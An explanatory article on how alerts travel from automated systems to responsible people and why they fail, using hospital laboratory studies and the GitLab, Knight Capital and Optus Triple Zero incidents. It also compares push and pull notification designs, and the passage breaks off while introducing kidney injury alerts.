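# Alert delivery and alarm fatigue in human oversight of automated systems

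## From an event to a human response

Human oversight of an automated system means that a person can check what the system is doing and step in when it goes wrong. Few overseers watch constantly, so most depend on alerts to know when to look. A nurse looks after several patients at once, a control-room operator runs a whole plant from a few screens, and an engineer on call for a website spends part of the shift asleep.

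Such a message is an *alert*, meant to make a particular person look at something and, if needed, act. An *alarm* is an alert, usually a sound or a light, about a condition that needs a timely human response. The *responsible person* is whoever has both the duty and the power to act on the alert. A night technician who can see that a server has failed but is not allowed to restart it is not the responsible person, even if the alerts go to that technician's phone.

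For decades, hospital laboratories have had to get urgent results to someone who will act on them. According to *Challenges with communication of critical laboratory results in a resource-limited setting*, a South African study, George Lundberg first described the *critical result* in 1972 as a laboratory value suggesting that the patient is in imminent danger unless someone intervenes in time. In 1981 Lundberg described a nine-step "brain-to-brain loop" that runs from ordering a test to acting on the result. Reporting the result is the seventh step, and someone still has to interpret it and act on it.

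### The path of one laboratory result

Suppose a blood test shows a potassium level of 6.5 millimoles per litre. Too much potassium can stop the heart, and Siriraj Hospital in Bangkok treats any level above 5.9 as critical. *The effect of laboratory critical value reporting on patient management* (Wongkrajang, Leelanuwatkul and colleagues, 2025) describes how the hospital reports such a result. The laboratory's software flags the value. Staff check it for analytical errors and then telephone the ward, where a nurse or another qualified person gives their name and reads the number back. A technician enters that name in the laboratory's system, which also records the time of the call.

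Most alerts, in hospitals and elsewhere, travel some version of this path.

| Stage | What happens to the potassium result | Evidence that the stage took place |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The analyser measures a dangerous level that is really there | A second sample gives the same value |
| Recording | The software stores and flags the value | A log entry |
| Addressing | A rule or a technician picks the person to tell | The log names someone who is on duty and in charge of this patient |
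| Delivery | The message arrives on a phone or screen that this person uses | A receipt from the device, or a voice on the line |
| Noticing | The recipient becomes aware of the message | The recipient answers the call or opens the message |
| Understanding | The recipient grasps which patient is in danger, and how urgently | The recipient reads the value back and can say what it calls for |
| Action | Someone treats the patient, or decides for a reason not to | An order, a treatment or a note in the patient's record |

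A log entry shows that a system recorded an event, but not that the event was real or that anyone was notified or responded. For example, blood cells that burst in the tube leak potassium and give a high reading for a healthy patient, which is one reason to check before calling. In January 2018 Siriraj's laboratory produced 2,722 critical values, and its staff notified the wards of 1,870. Most of the remaining 852 were repeats, since the hospital's rule was to call only the first time for every test except glucose and potassium. But 167 were not called because of "autoverification", in which the software released the result without a technician's check. The log contained all 2,722 values, so auditing it alone would not have revealed that these calls were never made.

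What can count as evidence of delivery depends on how the message travels. A *push notification* is a message that the system sends to a person who has not asked for it, such as a page or a phone call. A *pull notification* is information that waits in an inbox, a log or a dashboard until a person looks. Sending a push notification does not guarantee that it arrives. For hospital alarms, *Medical electrical equipment* (2020), a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), reserves the name "distributed alarm system" for equipment in which every link either confirms that the alarm reached the next link or raises an alarm about its own failure. Equipment that passes on alarm information without that guarantee has a different name, and any remote receiver that cannot meet the requirement, such as a one-way pager, must carry a warning that nobody should rely on it for alarms.

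After an alert is delivered, its effect depends on the person who receives it. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) sets out a model from the psychology of warning labels and signals, in which a warning leaves a source, passes through a channel, and then has to get through the receiver's attention, comprehension, attitudes and beliefs, and motivation before it changes behaviour. *Preface to the Special Issue* (Mayhorn and Wogalter) adds that processing may start on delivery and continues only if nothing blocks it. Beliefs and motivation are easy to overlook, but a nurse may understand that the screen shows a dangerous potassium level and still assume the sample was spoiled, like the last four.

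### Acknowledgement, escalation and approval

Because noticing and understanding are invisible from outside, systems ask for a sign. An *acknowledgement* is a recorded sign from the recipient that the alert was seen; it does not show that anyone did anything. (Usage varies. For IEC an alarm is "acknowledged" once the operator has silenced its sound, and a separate state, "responsibility accepted", records that someone has taken the problem on.)

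At a Houston hospital for US military veterans, an unacknowledged alert was poor evidence that the message had been missed. The hospital's record system listed alerts about abnormal scans in a window that appeared whenever a doctor signed on, and clicking an alert counted as acknowledging it. In *Communication Outcomes of Critical Imaging Results in a Computerized Notification System*, Singh, Arora and colleagues (2007) tracked 1,017 of these alerts and examined 368 that no doctor had opened. Someone had responded to the finding anyway in 293 of those cases. In 45, the doctor did not know about the finding about four weeks later, or the researchers could not reach the doctor to ask.

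Opening an alert was also poor evidence that a doctor had acted on it. *Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting* (Singh, Thomas and colleagues, 2009) tracked 1,196 alerts, of which doctors opened 979. After four weeks, 92 alerts had led to no follow-up, such as a further test or a call to the patient. The rate was 7.3% for opened alerts and 9.7% for unopened ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Those percentages imply that about 71 of the 92 alerts without follow-up had been opened. Eleven of the 92 patients turned out to have a newly diagnosed cancer.

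When no one answers an alert, or when it is too important to leave with one person, the system can *escalate* it by passing it to another person or a stronger channel. IHE, an initiative that gets medical equipment from different makers to exchange data, describes a scheme for this in its *PCD Profile Alert Communication Management Overview*. The bedside device reports the alert, a managing program works out whom to notify, and another program sends the message to a phone or pager, which returns a receipt if it can. The escalation step is meant to eliminate notification "black holes". Escalating because no one has answered requires a channel that can carry a reply, since with a one-way pager the system can't tell from silence whether anyone has seen the alert.

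When a system sends an *approval request*, it halts until a person answers, whereas after an alert it keeps running and the danger grows if nobody responds. For example, an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, might stop and ask before it deletes a database. People under pressure therefore tend to leave alerts unread but approve requests too readily, because saying yes is the quickest way to get the work moving again.

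### What five stages at 95% add up to

After recording, five stages remain: addressing, delivery, noticing, understanding and action. Suppose each succeeds 95% of the time, whatever happened at the others. The share of recorded messages that end in action is then

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77.

If each of five stages succeeds 95% of the time, then out of 100 messages, 95 go to the right person and about 90 arrive. The recipient notices 86, understands 81 and acts on 77. Nearly a quarter of the messages lead to no action, although an auditor who inspected any one stage would find that it failed only 5% of the time. For 99 messages in 100 to lead to action, each stage would have to succeed about 99.8% of the time.

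The multiplication also explains why a better detector cannot make up for losses at later stages. A detector's errors are either *false alarms*, which are alerts about problems that do not exist, or *missed events*, which are real problems that produce no alert. If the laboratory's detector catches 90% of dangerous results, about 70% of all dangerous results lead to action after the five later stages. A perfect detector would raise that only to 77%, because the additional results it catches are subject to the same losses. If the detector already catches 99%, perfecting it adds less than one percentage point, while raising delivery alone from 95% to 99% adds about three.

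Real alert paths differ from this calculation because failures cluster and people can learn of events in other ways. A message server that is down for one night loses everything sent that night, and a good yearly average can hide the loss. Among the 293 Houston cases in which someone responded without opening the alert, the doctor who had ordered the scan responded first in 163 and another doctor in 52. In 65, the response came when the patient returned to the clinic, and in five the patient phoned to ask. Because of these other routes, the hospital lost track of only about 4% of its abnormal findings, even though more than a third of its alerts sat unopened. The 77% describes the alert path alone. An unattended program running overnight has no patient who comes back and asks, so the calculation for the alert path alone is probably the better guide for that kind of system.

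### Not reaching people, and reaching them too often

Oversight that depends on alerts can fail because the message does not arrive or because it no longer prompts anyone to act. In Houston, 40 of the doctors whom Singh and colleagues telephoned in the 2007 study did not know about the abnormal scan. In the 2009 study, by contrast, about 71 alerts were opened but, for whatever reason, not followed up.

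One possible reason is *alarm fatigue*, a decline in people's response to alerts after exposure to many that needed no action. IEC notes that an operator in this condition can respond inadequately, late or not at all. Studies of bedside monitors have examined the effect most closely, but the conditions for it also exist in outpatient clinics. A 2013 survey of primary care doctors in the veterans' health system, summarised by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), found an average of 63 alerts a day, and most of the doctors said they received more than they could manage. *Understanding the management of electronic test result notifications in the outpatient setting* describes focus groups at two of the system's facilities, where doctors reported that many of their alerts had nothing to do with abnormal results, and they thought many of these unnecessary.

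A sender can't easily tell a delivery failure from alarm fatigue, because in both cases an alert goes out and nothing happens. The natural remedy is to send more alerts, by copying in a colleague, repeating the message or adding a second channel. This may well work if the problem was delivery, but it adds to the alert volume that causes fatigue. If a clinic copied every alert to one more doctor, the average would rise from 63 alerts a day to 126 with no increase in the number of sick patients.

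The same goes for a more sensitive detector. When dangerous events are rare, even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms, and the extra messages compete for the same attention. The laboratory in the earlier example catches 90% of dangerous results and acts on about 70%. If a detector that caught every dangerous result sent so many more alerts that the rate of noticing fell from 95% to 85%, the share ending in action would be 69%, very slightly lower than before.

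Sending an alert to more people can do harm even apart from the added load. In the 2009 Houston study, the system sometimes alerted two doctors instead of one. The odds that nobody opened the alert doubled in these cases, as did the odds that nobody followed it up in time, even though Singh and colleagues counted follow-up by either doctor as a success. The researchers suspect that each doctor assumed the other was dealing with it, and seven of the doctors they telephoned volunteered that somebody else was responsible. The finding needs some care because the second alert went out when a trainee, a specialist or a stand-in had ordered the test, so these cases already involved an awkward handover. The estimate for missed follow-up is also uncertain, ranging from almost no effect (1.06) to more than a tripling of the odds (3.48). Still, it is hard to read the result as support for copying more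 people in.

Siriraj's laboratory has considered making fewer calls. Wongkrajang and colleagues suggest telephoning only the first critical glucose value for each patient, provided that the clinicians agree. Of 182 patients whose critical glucose results at first led only to monitoring, 68 were later treated because of a bedside test, so the laboratory's call probably did not prompt their treatment. The IEC classes an alarm as needing no action if the operator already knows about the condition. Fewer calls would let ward staff give more attention to the rest, but if the first call did not reach the right person, no second call would follow.

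## Where messages stop between the record and the responsible person

Before reducing its alerts, an organisation needs to know whether its current ones are arriving, and it can rarely tell from its own logs. The four cases below come from a hospital, a software company, a stockbroker and a telephone network. In each, a system produced a message about the problem, but the message did not reach a person who would act on it. It stopped at a different point each time, so a repair that worked in one case could have been useless in another.

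### Alerts addressed to the laboratory

The Houston veterans' hospital also sends alerts about bowel cancer screening. The screening test looks for hidden blood in the stool, and a positive result usually calls for a colonoscopy. The hospital required an electronic alert to the patient's clinician for every positive result, yet 40% of the positive results that called for a colonoscopy had no documented response after two weeks. Singh, Wilson and colleagues (2009) investigated why in *Improving follow-up of abnormal cancer screens using electronic health records*.

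The researchers tracked 490 alerts between May 2008 and March 2009. About three weeks after each one, a doctor read the patient's record for any sign of a response, such as a referral, a note that someone had told the patient, or a reason why a colonoscopy was unsuitable. If there was none, a second investigator checked the record and telephoned the clinician, who might have acted without writing it down. The researchers then interviewed three primary care doctors whose patients had received no follow-up. These interviews led them to a specialist, the laboratory and the computer staff.

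The doctors' answers suggested that alerts were not reaching them consistently, and the problem began with how tests were ordered. Because many patients never return the cardboard test card they take home, nobody entered an order until a card arrived at the laboratory. By then the technician often could not tell which doctor had handed it out, so laboratory staff entered one of their own colleagues as the ordering clinician. This looked safe because the software was supposed to copy every high-priority alert to the patient's primary care doctor, whoever had placed the order.

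In these cases the software sent the primary care doctor no copy, because someone had set the rule for default recipients wrongly. Whenever the laboratory colleague stood in as the ordering clinician, only that colleague received the alert, without knowing that nobody else had it. Singh and colleagues never found out when or how the setting had gone wrong. The hospital corrected it on 28 November 2008.

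| Alerts without timely follow-up | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory stand-in listed as ordering clinician | 29.9% of 117 | 5.4% of 55 |
| All other alerts | 4.5% of 243 | 6.6% of 75 |

Before-and-after comparisons at a single hospital are often weak evidence, but the bottom row strengthens this one. If doctors had simply become more diligent that winter, follow-up of the other alerts should have improved too, but it did not. The tracking data also confirmed that primary care doctors were now receiving the alerts that had previously gone only to the stand-in.

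About 70% of the misaddressed results had received timely follow-up even before the correction, presumably because doctors came across them by other routes, as they did with the unopened scan alerts at the same hospital. This helped to hide the fault. Although a third of the alerts were going to the wrong person, the percentages imply that about 87% of all positive results still got a timely response, and the remaining 13% could easily have been blamed on busy doctors.

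### Rejected failure emails at GitLab

GitLab runs a website where programmers store and share their work. Late on 31 January 2017, one of its engineers was trying to repair a lagging copy of the main database when he deleted a directory on the wrong server. He noticed after a second or two, but only about 4.5 of roughly 300 gigabytes remained.

The team then looked for a backup, and GitLab (2017) listed what they found in a first account published the next day. The daily backup program belonged to an older version of the database software than the one in use, so it had been failing without producing a usable copy. The online storage meant to hold the backups was empty. None of the five backup and replication techniques worked reliably or had ever been set up properly. The company recovered most of its data only because the same engineer had made a copy about six hours earlier for unrelated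 work. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) estimates that the incident affected roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

According to a later account by Voss, the backup program sent an email whenever something went wrong, but the receiving mail system had been rejecting those emails for months. It rejected them under DMARC, a scheme against forged email. The owner of a domain (the part of an address after the @ sign) publishes a policy for messages that claim to come from that domain but fail a check of their origin, and the receiving server can refuse them. A genuine email from a backup job also fails this check if nobody has set the job up to pass it.

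Nobody noticed because the program sent an email only when a backup failed. An empty inbox could therefore mean that the backup had worked, or that both the backup and the email had failed. Once the mail path breaks, every later backup failure also goes unreported until someone fixes it. A *heartbeat*, a regular signal whose absence raises an alert, would have removed the ambiguity.

GitLab could reach its engineers through another channel. At about 10 pm that same evening, they received a page about the lagging database copy and started work on it. Sending each backup email twice would not have helped, because both emails would have been rejected.

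### Ninety-seven emails before the market opened

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, made trades in about 45 minutes that cost it more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US securities regulator, reconstructs the morning. (Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings.)

Over the preceding days, a technician had installed new code on the servers that sent Knight's orders to the stock exchanges, but had missed one of the eight. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a switch that had once turned Power Peg on. When orders carrying the switch reached the eighth server, Power Peg started and kept sending orders without checking how many shares it had already traded. It produced 4 million trades from 212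 customer orders.

An internal system at Knight had been sending emails about the fault since about 8:01 am, as the servers processed some orders for trading before the market opened at 9:30. The emails identified the order router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". By 9:30 the system had sent 97 of them to a group of staff. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

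Nobody used the messages after the market opened either, when they might have shortened the search for the cause. The technology team looked for the fault while the servers kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and Power Peg then started on those as well.

The SEC concluded that a procedure for bringing these emails into Knight's monitoring could have prevented the losses. That seems right, but someone would also have had to understand the emails. An engineer who knew the router's history would have understood "Power Peg disabled" to mean that something was calling a function retired nine years earlier. Anyone else might have taken it as good news, since Power Peg was supposed to be disabled. If many such emails also arrived on ordinary mornings, ignoring them was a reasonable habit. A usable alert would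 have combined the 97 emails into one, explained the error, and gone to someone allowed to disconnect the router. Knight had no clear guidance on when its staff should disconnect it.

Unlike the emails, Knight's risk monitor had people watching it. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the monitor raised no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so viewers had to know them by heart. It also fell behind when trading was heavy.

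### The Optus emergency call outage

Triple Zero (000) is Australia's emergency number. On 18 September 2025 a fault at Optus, a large mobile operator, blocked many emergency calls for almost 14 hours, mostly in South Australia, Western Australia and the Northern Territory. AAP, the Australian news agency, reports that 455 of 605 emergency calls failed. *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*, by Chisholm, a deputy secretary at the federal communications department, links the failure to three deaths. *Optus triple-0 failure*, a later press report by Newell, gives two.

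Optus commissioned an independent review from Kerry Schott, an executive, and released it that December. TelSoc's *CommsDay Story of the Week* details its findings. The fault began during a firewall upgrade by Nokia, an Optus contractor. Engineers locked a gateway that calls pass through without first diverting its traffic. Ordinary calls were soon rerouted automatically, but most emergency calls were not.

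| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Shortly after midnight | Engineers lock the gateway and emergency calls begin to fail |
| Minutes later | A first alert appears, and Nokia puts it down to the planned work |
| About half an hour after that | A second alert appears; Optus opens an incident and asks whether the firewall work is the cause |
| 10:13 am | The first of five customers tells Optus that Triple Zero is not working |
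| 1:31 pm | South Australia's ambulance service contacts Optus, which then tests emergency calls |
| 1:51 pm | Optus declares a major incident |
| 2:20 pm | Optus tells Nokia to unlock the gateway, and service returns within minutes |

DITRDCSA's *Optus situation report* (2025), an internal document from the communications department, puts the earliest affected calls at 12:17 am. So more than 13 hours passed before Optus tested an emergency call, and the repair then took less than an hour.

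Schott thought it astounding that engineers could overlook alerts because an upgrade was under way, when the upgrade itself might have caused an unexpected problem. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a post on a blog about software failures, criticizes the review for judging in hindsight. It argues that signals during maintenance are often ambiguous and that the review barely examines why the engineers' interpretation made sense to them that night.

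The engineers were right that the upgrade had caused the alerts, but wrong to judge the harm from the cause alone. A locked gateway can set off alerts whether or not its traffic has another route, so someone had to look at the traffic or place a test call to tell which was happening. The checks engineers ran after the work showed call failures rising, but they missed that too. The blog's criticism matters most for choosing a remedy, because telling engineers to be more careful does not help them read an ambiguous alert. A rule that they place a test emergency call after locking a gateway would probably have exposed this fault within minutes.

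They had little other information to act on. Optus monitored Triple Zero calls only as a national total, which hid a failure in a few states. Telstra, the rival company that answers emergency calls before passing them to police, fire or ambulance services, did not notice the failure either. Only 66 of the affected callers got through by switching to another network. iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage* reports that Telstra could not detect such a small rise in calls from other networks over 14 hours, or any drop in calls from Optus.

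#### Five callers and a script

Between 10:13 am and 2:11 pm, five customers contacted Optus and correctly reported that they could not reach Triple Zero. The call centre staff followed a script about whether the caller was in immediate danger, and they escalated none of the reports.

In this case, nothing technical stopped the reports from reaching the network engineers. The people who heard them had a duty to the caller, but apparently none to tell the engineers that emergency calls were failing. The order to unlock the gateway came 49 minutes after the ambulance service's message. If Optus had acted as quickly on the first customer's report, service would have returned soon after 11 am, more than three hours earlier than it did. This estimate is optimistic, because an ambulance service carries more weight than one customer who might have a faulty handset. But a test call would have been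 enough to show whether the handset or the network was at fault.

#### Notices to a disused address

Optus also had to notify the government. At 2:45 pm it emailed the communications department to say that some customers in two states were having trouble with Triple Zero calls (Optus, 2025). Seven minutes later it wrote that services were back to normal and that 10 calls might have been affected.

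Both emails went to an address that the department had stopped using for such notices a week earlier, according to SBS's *Optus sent triple-zero outage notification to the wrong email address, department says*. Newswav's *Australia’s telecom company sent outage alerts to wrong emails* adds that the department had announced the change on 27 August and promised to monitor the old address temporarily. Optus had already used the new address for other incidents. The old mailbox accepted the emails and sent no automatic reply, so Optus had no sign that anything was wrong.

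Officials told the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee (2025) that they found the emails only after learning of the outage from the regulator. The regulator's chair had called at 3:30 pm on 19 September, almost 25 hours after Optus sent the first notice. The following Monday the department asked Optus to use the new address, and an Optus manager promised to add it to the company's database.

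The wrong address probably mattered less than the contents of the notice. Service was already back by 2:45 pm, so reading the notice promptly could not have restored any calls. A member of the minister's staff did receive copies and did not pass them on to the department, which is easier to understand given that they described a resolved problem affecting two states and perhaps ten calls. The department receives many notices of short outages, and even at the correct address this one might well have looked like another of them.

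The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA, 2026) sued Optus Mobile in July 2026, alleging 1,005 breaches of each of two duties: to give callers access to the emergency service and to carry their calls to it. (The figure of 605 counts telephone numbers, so repeated calls may explain some of the difference between 605 and 1,005.) The allegations concern the failed calls, not the alerts or the notices, so the case does not settle who should have acted on which warning. Optus said it was reviewing the allegations, according to *Australian regulator commences court proceedings against Singtel’s Optus* (The Business Times, 2026).

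### Five kinds of break

The cases suggest a classification by what became of the message.

| Break | What it means | Example | What an investigator finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recipient | Someone else gets the message, and the responsible person gets nothing | Houston's screening alerts | A delivery record with the wrong name on it |
| Failed transport | The message has the right address but does not arrive | GitLab's backup emails | An entry in the sender's log and nothing in the inbox |
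| Unread channel | The message arrives somewhere that nobody routinely looks | Knight's 97 emails; Optus's notices to the government | Unopened messages |
| No owner | People learn of the problem, but none of them has the job of dealing with it or passing it on | The five calls to Optus | Several people who knew |
| Explained away | The responsible person sees the message and accepts a harmless explanation without checking it | The alerts during the Optus upgrade | A reason on file, but no test of it |

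"Wrong recipient" and "no owner" are easy to confuse, because in both cases the person who has the message does nothing. In Houston, each patient had a responsible doctor, and correcting one setting was enough to reach that doctor. At the Optus call centre, nobody had the job of receiving reports that Triple Zero was down, so someone had to be given that job before the reports could be sent to the right person.

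Each kind of failure needs a different fix. A second channel might have delivered the warnings that GitLab's emails did not. During the Optus upgrade, it would have given the engineers another alert to attribute to the upgrade. In Houston, training doctors to check their inboxes would not have helped with the alerts that never reached those inboxes.

A message can also fail at several points on its way to the responsible person. Knight's emails went unread, and they went to a group in which nobody was assigned to act on them. Had Knight moved them to a screen that everyone watched, each person might still have left them to somebody else. An investigator who finds one failure should therefore trace the rest of the path before naming the cause. Houston needed only one correction to bring the misaddressed alerts into line with the rest.

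The table excludes failures of detection, where better delivery would not have helped because there was no message to deliver. Knight's risk monitor raised no alert when an account passed its limit, and Optus's national call figures did not show a regional failure.

### Tracing backwards from the missing action

Singh and colleagues used the alert system's log to list the alerts, but they chose whom to interview by starting from patients who should have had follow-up and had not. This differs from the obvious way to audit such a system, which is to follow messages forwards from the log. Most organisations could use Singh and colleagues' method, with some additions from the other cases.

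1. Collect cases in which someone should have acted and did not. Where possible, look beyond the alert log, in patient records, customer complaints or failed attempts to restore a backup. A log contains only the problems that the system managed to record.
2. Rule out action that nobody wrote down. In Houston this took a telephone call to the clinician. Without such calls, poor record-keeping can look like a lost message.
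3. Ask the responsible person what they received, and when. If nobody can say who that person was, the break may be "no owner", and the search can turn to who knew of the problem.
4. Work back from that person one stage at a time, looking for evidence at the receiving end of each link. For an email this means the recipient's inbox first, then the receiving server's record of rejected mail, and only then the sender's log.
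5. Where the trail stops, find out what the people there were trying to do. The Houston technicians entered a colleague's name because the card often gave no doctor's name and they had to complete the order. An investigator who merely forbade this would have left them with orders that they could not complete.
6. Count the other messages that took the same path. Three doctors' missing alerts led to a fault that affected more than a third of all positive screening results.
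7. Make the repair, confirm that the right person now receives the messages, and measure the outcome again. Messages that the fault never touched can serve as a comparison.

Starting from the missing action also saves work. The published percentages imply that, before the Houston correction, about 46 of 360 results lacked timely follow-up, and about 35 of those 46 had gone to the laboratory stand-in. An investigator who reviewed ten cases without follow-up would therefore expect seven or eight to share the same wrong recipient, a pattern that is easy to notice. Ten alerts drawn at random from the log would include about three that had gone to the stand-in, and only one of those would have lacked follow-up. All three would also show a successful delivery to a named member of staff.

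The method needs a failure to start from. A failed backup harms nobody until someone needs the backup, so GitLab had no missing action to investigate until the data was gone. For faults like this, an organisation has to create its own cases by trying to restore a backup, or by planting a test alert and seeing who responds.

Starting from a known disaster also makes the warnings before it look clearer than they were. Surfing Complexity's complaint about the Schott review applies to any backward trace that ends in "explained away". Looking up similar messages that turned out to be harmless partly corrects for this. The Optus fault came with the sixteenth of eighteen planned firewall upgrades, after the first fifteen had gone well. If those fifteen had set off the same alerts, the engineers had learned to ignore them, and the system needed alerts that differed between harmless and dangerous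 upgrades. If the earlier upgrades had not set off those alerts, the engineers had good reason to be suspicious on the sixteenth, and an investigator should ask what kept them from acting.

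## Choosing between push and pull notification

Once a message can reach the responsible person, someone has to decide whether it should interrupt them. A push notification usually arrives sooner, but it takes attention every time, even when nothing is wrong. A pull notification takes no attention until someone checks it, but it is useless if nobody does. Knight Capital's 97 unread emails were in practice pull notifications.

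There are several options between push and pull. A system can interrupt immediately, or hold the message for a convenient moment, which either the system or the recipient picks. It can also collect messages into a digest sent at set times, or leave them in an inbox.

### Four ways of interrupting a game

*Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) describes an experiment in which 36 volunteers played a video game while small puzzles interrupted them. In the game, figures jumped from a building, and the player moved stretcher-bearers to bounce each one at three successive points to get it to safety. In each puzzle, the player had to match a coloured shape by colour or by shape. The puzzle covered the game, which kept running underneath.

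Each round lasted four and a half minutes and contained 59 jumpers and 80 puzzles. McFarlane told the players that both tasks mattered equally. After an hour of practice, each player played two rounds under each of four methods, in an order that varied between players.

| Method | When the puzzles appeared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | As soon as each one arose | Promptest answers, but the most mistakes on the puzzles |
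| Negotiated | A blank puzzle flashed up briefly, and the player chose when to start | Most jumpers saved, but later answers and more puzzles left undone |
| Mediated | The program held puzzles back while many jumpers were on screen, unless the queue grew too long | Fewer jumpers saved than with negotiation, but few puzzles left undone |
| Scheduled | All waiting puzzles appeared together every 25 seconds | Fewest jumpers saved, late answers and more puzzles left undone |

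One player, for example, saved 80 of 118 jumpers with no interruptions, 65 with negotiated ones, 46 with immediate or mediated ones, and 39 with scheduled ones. McFarlane concludes that negotiation is the best general choice, but that immediate interruption is better when small differences in promptness are critical.

The scheduled method's poor results probably reflect the design of this game more than a weakness of digests. Puzzles arose every 3.4 seconds on average, so a batch held about seven, and the player had to finish them all before seeing the game again, where a jumper needed all three bounces within 14 seconds. Someone reading a digest at a desk can usually stop halfway. Some of the unfinished puzzles were also unavoidable, because any that arose after the last scheduled switch could not appear before the round ended.

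The experiment's more serious limit as a guide to alerts is that every puzzle was genuine, so players had no false alarms to learn to ignore. They also could not leave a puzzle unread for a week, as people do with messages in an inbox. Players disagreed about negotiation, which 17 liked best and five ranked last.

### Pushing laboratory results to doctors

Hospitals have tested push notifications in real clinical work, where a result otherwise often waits in the computer until a doctor looks. Kuperman, Teich and colleagues (1999), in *Improving Response to Critical Laboratory Results with Automation*, ran a randomised trial of automatic paging. A program checked for 12 dangerous conditions, such as a bad combination of a test result and a drug. It paged the doctor covering the patient in half of the cases and sent nothing in the other half.

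Across 192 cases, paging cut the median time until a doctor ordered suitable treatment from 1.6 hours to 1.0, but the average fell only from 4.6 hours to 4.1. The averages are far above the medians because some patients in both groups waited many hours, and paging evidently did not prevent most of these long waits. The trial found no difference in adverse events, though 192 cases are too few to rule one out.

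The page made more difference for conditions that fell outside the laboratory's own criteria for reporting a critical result. That makes sense if the laboratory was already telephoning about results that met the criteria, because the page then added a second push for those results but replaced a pull for the rest. A 2006 trial at a Toronto hospital fits this reading. The comparison group already got a telephone call to the ward, and the median response time was 16 minutes with automatic paging and 39.5 minutes without it, but with 165 results the difference could have been due to chance.

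#### Notifications that doctors asked for

Three emergency departments in New York let doctors and physician assistants request a phone notification for any test they were waiting on. *Decreasing the Lag Between Result Availability and Decision-Making in the Emergency Department* (Koziatek, Swartz and colleagues, 2019) compared a year of visits with and without these requests.

| Result and next step | Median minutes without notification | Median minutes with notification |
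|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray to decision to admit or discharge | 80 | 56 |
| Basic blood chemistry to the same decision | 128 | 116 |
| Urine test to the same decision | 105 | 55 |
| Test for respiratory viruses and bacteria to the same decision | 80 | 37 |
| Abnormal clotting test to ordering a lung scan | 14 | 6 |
| Very low haemoglobin to ordering a transfusion | 36 | 17 |

The last comparison rests on 18 notifications and could be due to chance. The others are unlikely to be due to chance, but they don't show that the notifications caused the whole gain. Doctors may have requested notifications mainly for patients who needed only one more result before discharge, and such patients leave quickly anyway. The doctors who used notifications most may also work faster than their colleagues, which could skew the comparison because 15 people accounted for about 80% of the notifications.

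Koziatek and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Verma and others that avoids this problem. Phone notifications of results for troponin, a blood test for heart damage, brought the decision forward by 26 minutes, about the same as the gain for chest X-rays. But *Push notifications for critical labs results* (Adhyaru, Hilburn and colleagues, 2023) notes that the same trial found no effect on patients' overall length of stay in the department.

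Doctors requested notifications in only 2.7% of visits. They had to opt in again for every test, which must have deterred many. But unlike automatic pushing, the opt-in let doctors use their own knowledge of when a result would be useful to choose which notifications to receive. If the hospital had pushed every result to everyone, the gain per notification would probably have been much smaller.

#### Notifications that nobody acknowledged

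For three months in 2019, Adhyaru and colleagues automatically pushed critical results to the phones of each patient's treatment team in two Atlanta intensive care units. A doctor could acknowledge a result on the phone. If nobody did within ten minutes, a laboratory technician telephoned as before. Nearly all of the notifications went unacknowledged.

Doctors acknowledged 82 of 1,414 results, or 5.8%. The monthly rate stayed between 5.4% and 6.3% even though each new group of doctors received training and feedback. Some doctors already had the patient's record open and were dealing with the problem when the notification arrived. In other cases the notification went to team members who were no longer on duty. Doctors also rotated every month, so many were new to the app.

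The researchers count the 82 acknowledgements as 82 saved telephone calls, but only 81% came within ten minutes, so the technicians had probably already started calling about the other 15 or so. Because so few notifications were acknowledged, the technicians still had to call doctors about roughly 95% of the results, and those doctors now got a notification as well as a call. The low acknowledgement rate does not prove that doctors missed the results, and the pilot did not measure time to treatment.

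### A nightly email for results that can wait

At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, 41% of patients left before all their test results were final. Doctors judged about 9% of these late results potentially worth acting on, but were aware of only 38% of those. The hospital had already tried a pull system, a computer application for managing results, which had failed. Dalal, Schnipper and colleagues (2012) concluded in *Implementation and Evaluation of an Automated Email Notification System* that notifications have to go to a system doctors already use, which in this hospital meant email.

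At 12:01 each night, the new system checked for results that had become final during the day and emailed the hospital doctor who had been in charge of the patient. Family doctors in the hospital's network received a copy. To limit the load, the system sent at most one email per patient per day for each of three groups of tests. It left out a few routine measurements, and after the first email about bacterial cultures it sent another only for an abnormal result or when all the cultures were final.

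Dalal and colleagues randomised doctors rather than patients, and included only patients whose hospital doctor and family doctor were in the same group. They then surveyed the doctors of 441 patients. Among hospital doctors, 76% were aware of the late results with the emails and 38% without. Among family doctors, 57% were aware with the emails and 33% without. Awareness was self-reported, and many doctors did not return the survey.

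The emails had less effect on doctors' actions than on their awareness. A later review of patients' records at the same hospital covered 253 late results that called for action. Doctors had documented some action on 61% of those with an email and 56% of those without, a difference that could be due to chance. The emails did seem to speed up action, reducing the median time from 14 days to 9.

Those figures also show that batching added little delay. A result that becomes final at a random time of day waits an average of 12 hours for a midnight email. Sending each result immediately would have saved half a day in a process that took more than a week, but a patient with several pending tests would have generated several emails a day instead of one or two.

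### The kidney injury alerts

Many hospitals use push notifications to alert clinicians to acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of the kidneys' ability to filter blood, but randomised trials of these alerts have mostly had disappointing results. The condition seems well suited to push notification because it causes no symptoms at first, is associated with a much higher risk of death, and is missing from the patient's record in more than half of cases.

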